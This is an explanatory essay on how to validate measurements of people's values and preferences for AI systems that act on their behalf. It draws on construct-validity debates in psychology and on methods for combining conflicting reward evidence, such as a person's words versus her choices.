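The analyst can test each suspected cause of misleading agreement by changing it while leaving the value unchanged. This could mean rewording the question, correcting the belief, removing the observer, or retraining one method on separate data. If the methods still agree, that cause probably did not produce the agreement.

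### Patterns and what to test next

| Pattern | Possible explanations | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Methods agree, and values stay apart | The estimates are sound, or a false belief or common source affects all of them | Correct likely false beliefs, then predict choices in an unfamiliar setting |
| Methods agree, but values do not stay apart | The values really go together, the options bundle them, or both methods pick up something general, such as a wish to look good | Write options in which the values vary independently, and measure the suspected general trait |
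| Measures agree only within a method | Each method has its own bias, the methods measure different constructs, or one of them is too noisy | Check reliability, then see which method predicts outcomes that neither produced |
| Statements and reflection agree, but choices differ | Constraints, habit or ignorance shape the choices, or self-flattery shapes the words | Remove the constraint, supply the facts, and collect the answers in private |
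| Choices and feelings agree, but reflection differs | A cue draws the person toward something she does not endorse, the affective measure was fitted to choices, or the reflection is a rationalization | Measure wanting and liking separately, and repeat the reflection weeks later without reminders |

Only the pattern in the top row is a good reason to trust an estimate. If a system serves one person, the agreement must also hold within that person.

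Agreement within a method is easy to mistake for validation. For example, *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) identifies four families of instruments for measuring AI preferences in five published studies, including choices between described states of the world and tests of how many points a model gives up to avoid an unwanted outcome. Researchers had checked each family only against itself and had not compared the families on the same models and outcomes.

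When two methods disagree with a third, as in the last two rows, how much to trust the majority depends on whether the methods' errors are independent. If all three are independent and each is right 80% of the time, a two-to-one result leaves 80% confidence in the majority. But if the two that agree share all their errors, they count as one method, and confidence falls to 50%. Statements and reflective judgments are both verbal, so they may well count as little more than one method when they disagree with choices.

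### Stating the predictions in advance

Researchers can explain nearly every disagreement in the table in a way that protects the measure they prefer. When people's choices don't match their statements, an economist can say that people describe themselves too favorably, and a psychologist can say that the choices were artificial. If both would also have taken agreement as support for their measures, the result could not have counted against either one.

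Alexandrova and Haybron (2016) describe this problem in well-being research in *Is Construct Validation Valid?* Researchers check whether a measure has plausible correlations with things like income, health and friendship. But nearly everything in this field correlates with nearly everything else, and common sense supports both the claim that money buys happiness and its opposite. They imagine two measures, one more strongly related to relationships and the other to money, that could both pass as valid even if only one was right.

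In a global survey, people's evaluations of their lives correlated more closely with material prosperity, while their reported feelings correlated more closely with whether they had been treated with respect, had friends to count on or had learned something new. Some researchers preferred life evaluations because these were more sensitive to income and governance. One could just as easily prefer reported feelings because respect and friendship seem central to a good life. The correlations cannot settle which preference is right, so Alexandrova and Haybron recommend addressing the theoretical question before testing the measures, if possible.

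A useful plan for estimating values would specify which measures should agree and roughly how strongly, given their reliabilities. It would also name the rival constructs those measures should not correlate with, and specify which result would lead the analyst to drop a measure. Finally, it should predict where the methods will diverge, as the theory that addiction separates wanting from liking does. The general claim that people do not always act on their values is too vague to make such a prediction.

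Suppose an analyst thinks that Marta overstates her concern for sustainability to look good. The analyst could predict that she will rank sustainability lower when she answers anonymously, but that her ranking of comfort will not change. If this prediction has a 60% chance of coming true when she is overstating and a 10% chance when she is not, then its coming true multiplies the odds of overstatement by six. If the analyst would have taken any result as a sign of overstatement, the result does not change the odds.

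It is unreasonable to expect analysts to predict every correlation a measure should have. As Alexandrova and Haybron note, researchers who already knew them all would hardly need the measure. An analyst can instead predict every relationship except the one under study. In a study of whether parents value safety more than other people do, the analyst would predict that safety choices agree with safety rankings, but would not have to predict how the groups differ.

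### Why no single cutoff works

Researchers would like to know how high a correlation must be before they can trust a measure. Alexandrova and Haybron mention a study of 53 elderly people in which a life-satisfaction scale correlated at 0.43 with interview ratings of how active and interested in learning they were. This was adequate by the discipline's standards. But 0.43 may be close to the highest correlation that two noisy measures can reach, or barely above what similarity between the measures would produce on its own.

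The correlation also depends on who takes part. Suppose a value and the random error in each of two measures have the same variance, so the measures correlate at 0.5. In a group where the standard deviation of that value is half as large, the same measures correlate at 0.2 (0.25/1.25). A study of parents could therefore find a low correlation for safety simply because nearly all parents care about it.

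The evidence needed to trust a score also depends on how the score will be used. Messick (1995) argues in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that validity is a property of a score's meaning and the actions people base on it, not of the test itself. Besides general evidence about what a score means, users may therefore need evidence that it is relevant and useful for their particular purpose.

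Messick's example of reading ability shows that a test's purpose can change what counts as an error. In a test of subject knowledge, difficult wording makes poor readers seem to know less than they do. If the test only has to predict performance in a job that requires both knowledge and reading, the same wording makes it more useful. Marta's driving record similarly reflects her habits as well as her values. A traffic planner who wants to predict tomorrow's congestion should include her habits, but a system meant to infer her values should separate the two.

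Three uses need different evidence:

- **Describing a group.** A noisy measure may be good enough, because individual errors largely cancel out in an average. Shared biases do not, so the analyst also needs evidence about the level of the scores.
- **Predicting a choice.** Accuracy on new choices is the main test. The reason for that accuracy matters little until the conditions change.
- **Acting for a person.** The estimate must put her own values in the right order, for reasons that she would accept, and with enough confidence for the cost of a mistake.

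Suppose a correct action gains Marta 1 point, a wrong one loses her 9, and doing nothing is worth 0. Acting is then worthwhile only above 90% confidence. Two agreeing methods with independent errors give 94%, so the system should act, for an expected gain of about 0.4 points. If there is an even chance that the methods share their errors, confidence is 86%, and acting would lose about 0.4 points on average. If a wrong action lost her only 1 point, even the 80% confidence from a single method would be enough.

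The measurement theorist Michael Kane proposed spelling out the chain of assumptions between a score and its use, then testing the ones that most need support. In Kane's example, a placement test assigns students to remedial algebra or calculus. Kane examined seven assumptions, but Messick points out that Kane did not evaluate the scoring rule. A total score lets a student make up for weakness in one skill with strength in another, even if the course requires both.

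A weighted sum of values contains the same assumption. A navigation system that uses one will accept any amount of danger if the route saves enough minutes. Marta may instead want a minimum level of safety before time counts. All four methods could agree on the order of her values without revealing which rule she uses, so a system that acts for her would have to test the rule separately.

### The objection that validity is causal

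Psychologists still disagree about what validity is. *A Review of Key Likert Scale Development Advances* (2021) distinguishes those who apply the term to interpretations of scores, as Messick does, from those who apply it to tests. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) take the second view in *The Concept of Validity*, where they hold that a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. By this definition, no pattern of correlations makes a test valid.

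Correlation is neither sufficient nor necessary for measurement. Tall people tend to be heavier, so a bathroom scale's readings correlate with height, but the scale doesn't measure height. Thunder and lightning vary together because both depend on the same discharge and the distance to it, but a microphone doesn't measure light. A ruler can accurately measure a set of equally long rods, even though its readings can't correlate with a length that doesn't vary.

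The definition is convincing, and it exposes a weakness in the multitrait–multimethod matrix. Marta's statements could agree with her driving because a concern for safety causes both, or because road closures keep her off the dangerous route and her statements merely summarize her driving. The correlations could be identical in both cases, but only in the first is either measure valid for her concern for safety.

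The matrix is still useful despite this objection. A causal definition specifies what would make a measure valid, but an analyst still needs evidence that the condition holds. If concern for safety affects both measures, they should meet the matrix's criteria, so a failure to meet them counts against the causal claim. Meeting them makes some rival explanations less likely.

It is better to add direct evidence about causes. Borsboom and colleagues want researchers to study the processes through which an attribute affects the scores. Messick, although he defines validity differently, suggests that such studies may be the most illuminating evidence, and mentions asking people to think aloud as they answer. Experiments also help. If news of an accident outside the school raises parents' concern for safety, their safety rankings and routes should both change, but their views on fuel should not.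 Even then, the analyst must check that parents did not simply infer from the news what answer to give.

The condition that the attribute must exist is harder to meet when people construct their preferences on the spot. Two methods that lead a person to construct the same answer would agree even if she had no preference beforehand. The calculation at the start of this section has the same limitation, since it assumes that one value really matters more to her.

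### The objection that validation avoids theory

Alexandrova and Haybron accept the logic of construct validation, but they complain that, in practice, researchers rely on statistics and neglect the question of what they ought to measure.

Alexandrova and Haybron's main example is the Positive and Negative Affect Scale, a popular 20-item questionnaire about mood. Its developers started with a long list of English mood terms and used factor analysis to remove those that added little. The resulting items include "attentive", "alert" and "strong". Alexandrova and Haybron point out that the scale omits joy, sadness, tranquility and anxiety, which seem much more important to a happy life. Factor analysis may keep a word because its correlations are distinctive, whether or not the feeling it names matters much.

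They propose adding a condition, normative validity, which requires a measure to respect what is important about its construct. Researchers would have to explain why what they measure matters for well-being. If no theory of well-being gives it any importance, that would count against the measure.

The same complaint applies to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) reviewed papers in the field and found that 90% treated values as measurable, although most did not define them, and 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values. Developers cannot know whether a gap between what people choose and what they endorse on reflection is a measurement failure unless they specify whether a "value" is a craving, a considered goal or a moral principle.

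Given this objection, researchers who use the matrix need a theory to choose the traits, the expected correlations and the rival constructs. Statistics cannot supply that theory. A matrix of alertness and attentiveness could meet every criterion and still omit what makes people happy.

Theory will not settle everything. Alexandrova and Haybron acknowledge that philosophers disagree about how much life satisfaction matters, and they ask only that validation articles discuss the question. Researchers who disagree can still work out what each theory predicts and test the measures separately. For instance, if a person's well-being consists of pleasant experience, a measure of what she would endorse after reflection may be valid for her goals but the wrong guide to her well-being.

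### Which measure should have authority

Even with a complete theory and perfect measures, people could still disagree about what an assistant should do. Suppose we can accurately measure what draws a smoker from her choices, how much she enjoys each cigarette from her ratings, and her wish to quit from her reflective judgments. If she asks an assistant to order cigarettes, more data cannot determine which of these it should follow. If all three pointed toward smoking, the assistant would know what she wanted, but it would still have to consider the interests of a child in the next room.

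This objection is right, and researchers can't answer it with a validity coefficient. Messick goes further and says "validity judgments are value judgments", because the labels researchers give to scores and the uses they choose already involve values. Someone who thinks the nature of a good life is a purely moral question may also refuse to revise their answer based on any correlation.

Validation can still narrow the dispute. If the smoker says she wants to quit only when her doctor is in the room, quitting may not be a considered goal, and the case for giving her stated wish authority weakens. An analyst can also check whether the dispute affects the decision. When Marta's choices and reflection favor the same route, nobody has to decide which one has authority that morning.

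When the dispute does matter, the people affected should have a say in the rule for settling it. Marta could let her habits determine the music and her considered judgment determine the route when the children are in the car. Her rule is itself a stated preference and may need revision, but it makes explicit whether her habits or her judgment should decide. A developer who trains a system only on choices also sets such a rule, but without consulting her.

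### Acting while the methods conflict

A system may have to act before anyone resolves the conflict. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) discusses Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. She may praise toast to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily but give in to temptation. If one algorithm learns from her words and another from her meals, they may infer conflicting preferences with high confidence, and at least one must be wrong.

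The standard way to combine independent evidence is to multiply the probabilities. This works if both models are right about how Alice speaks and chooses, but it can give very inaccurate results if either is wrong. The following numbers are invented.

| | Toast | Cake | Pasta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred from her words | 94.9% | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| Inferred from her meals | 0.1% | 94.9% | 5.0% |
| Multiplied and rescaled | 21.6% | 21.6% | 56.8% |
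| Averaged | 47.5% | 47.5% | 5.0% |

Multiplying the probabilities makes pasta the most likely answer, although neither source gave it more than a 5% chance. This happens because each model gives the other's preferred answer a probability near zero, and such tiny probabilities are the least trustworthy part of a model that may be wrong. Averaging instead treats the sources as rival hypotheses, one of which is correct. Krasheninnikov and colleagues likewise recommend falling back on a broader range of possible rewards when sources conflict.

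They also describe an assistant that has to book Alice a flight. The options are nine hours for $1, five hours for $2, two hours for $6 and one hour for $9. She says she wants the shortest flight, but she has usually chosen cheap ones. Her words imply that an hour is worth $9 to her, while her choices imply about 11 cents.

Different ways of splitting the difference favor different flights. Averaging the two sets of reward weights favors the $2 flight. Averaging the two dollar values of an hour gives $4.56, which favors the $9 flight. The $6 flight has the smallest worst-case loss in dollars, at $6, compared with $29 for the $2 flight. The results differ because reward weights have no natural scale, so the choice of units determines how much each source counts.

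It would be better to ask a question that separates the hypotheses, such as whether Alice would pay $4 more to save three hours. A yes implies that an hour is worth more than $1.33 to her and leaves only the two faster flights, while a no leaves the two slower ones. One more question of this kind would show which flight to book. If her answers also determine which ticket she gets, she has less reason to say what sounds impressive.

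*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* later proves that combining two sources of evidence leaves fewer possible rewards than either source alone if each rules out something that the other allows. Most sources from the same environment seem to leave similar possibilities open, but evidence from several environments could reduce the ambiguity. A week of Marta's driving in another city may therefore be more informative than another year on the same roads. The proof assumes that the model of the person's behavior is correct, so it does not address the conflict between Alice's words and her meals.

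A system can also act in ways that keep its options open. Krasheninnikov and colleagues demonstrate this in a simulated kitchen where flour can become dough or pasta, dough can become cake or toast, and no step can be undone. If one source favors cake and the other toast, the robot should make dough, which both require, and then stop until it learns more. This lets it make progress without choosing between the sources.

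How cautious the robot should be depends on how wrong the sources might be. In one test, both sources also gave pasta a small positive value. If at least one source is right about everything, making dough is a sensible step. But if each source may have overrated its own favorite, pasta could be the best choice, and making dough would use up the flour. The main method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, allows for rewards that lead to mixtures of the behaviors the two sources recommend. Under its assumptions, following any of these rewards does no worse than following the worse of the two original ones. A variant also allows for each source being right about some features and wrong about others, which protects against more errors but gives the robot less guidance.

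The main method has a weakness when both sources share an error. If they lead a robot to the same behavior, the method treats that behavior as settled, and the robot will not ask about it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues accept this because a robot that questioned everything would be useless, but they recognize that the behavior may be undesirable. Their experiments used a very small environment and did not test how well a system learns by asking questions, so they do not show how the methods would perform with real people.

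Questions also take up a person's time. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that they should be relevant and timely, so a household robot should not ask about the color of the walls while it bakes a cake. Marta's system could learn how she weighs time against comfort by offering both routes on ordinary mornings, since a poor suggestion wastes only a few minutes. To learn how much she cares about safety, it could show her the accident figures and ask, but it should not test her by sending her down a dangerous road. It should also ask before doing something hard to reverse, such as buying her a yearly parking permit in the center, even if two of its methods agree.
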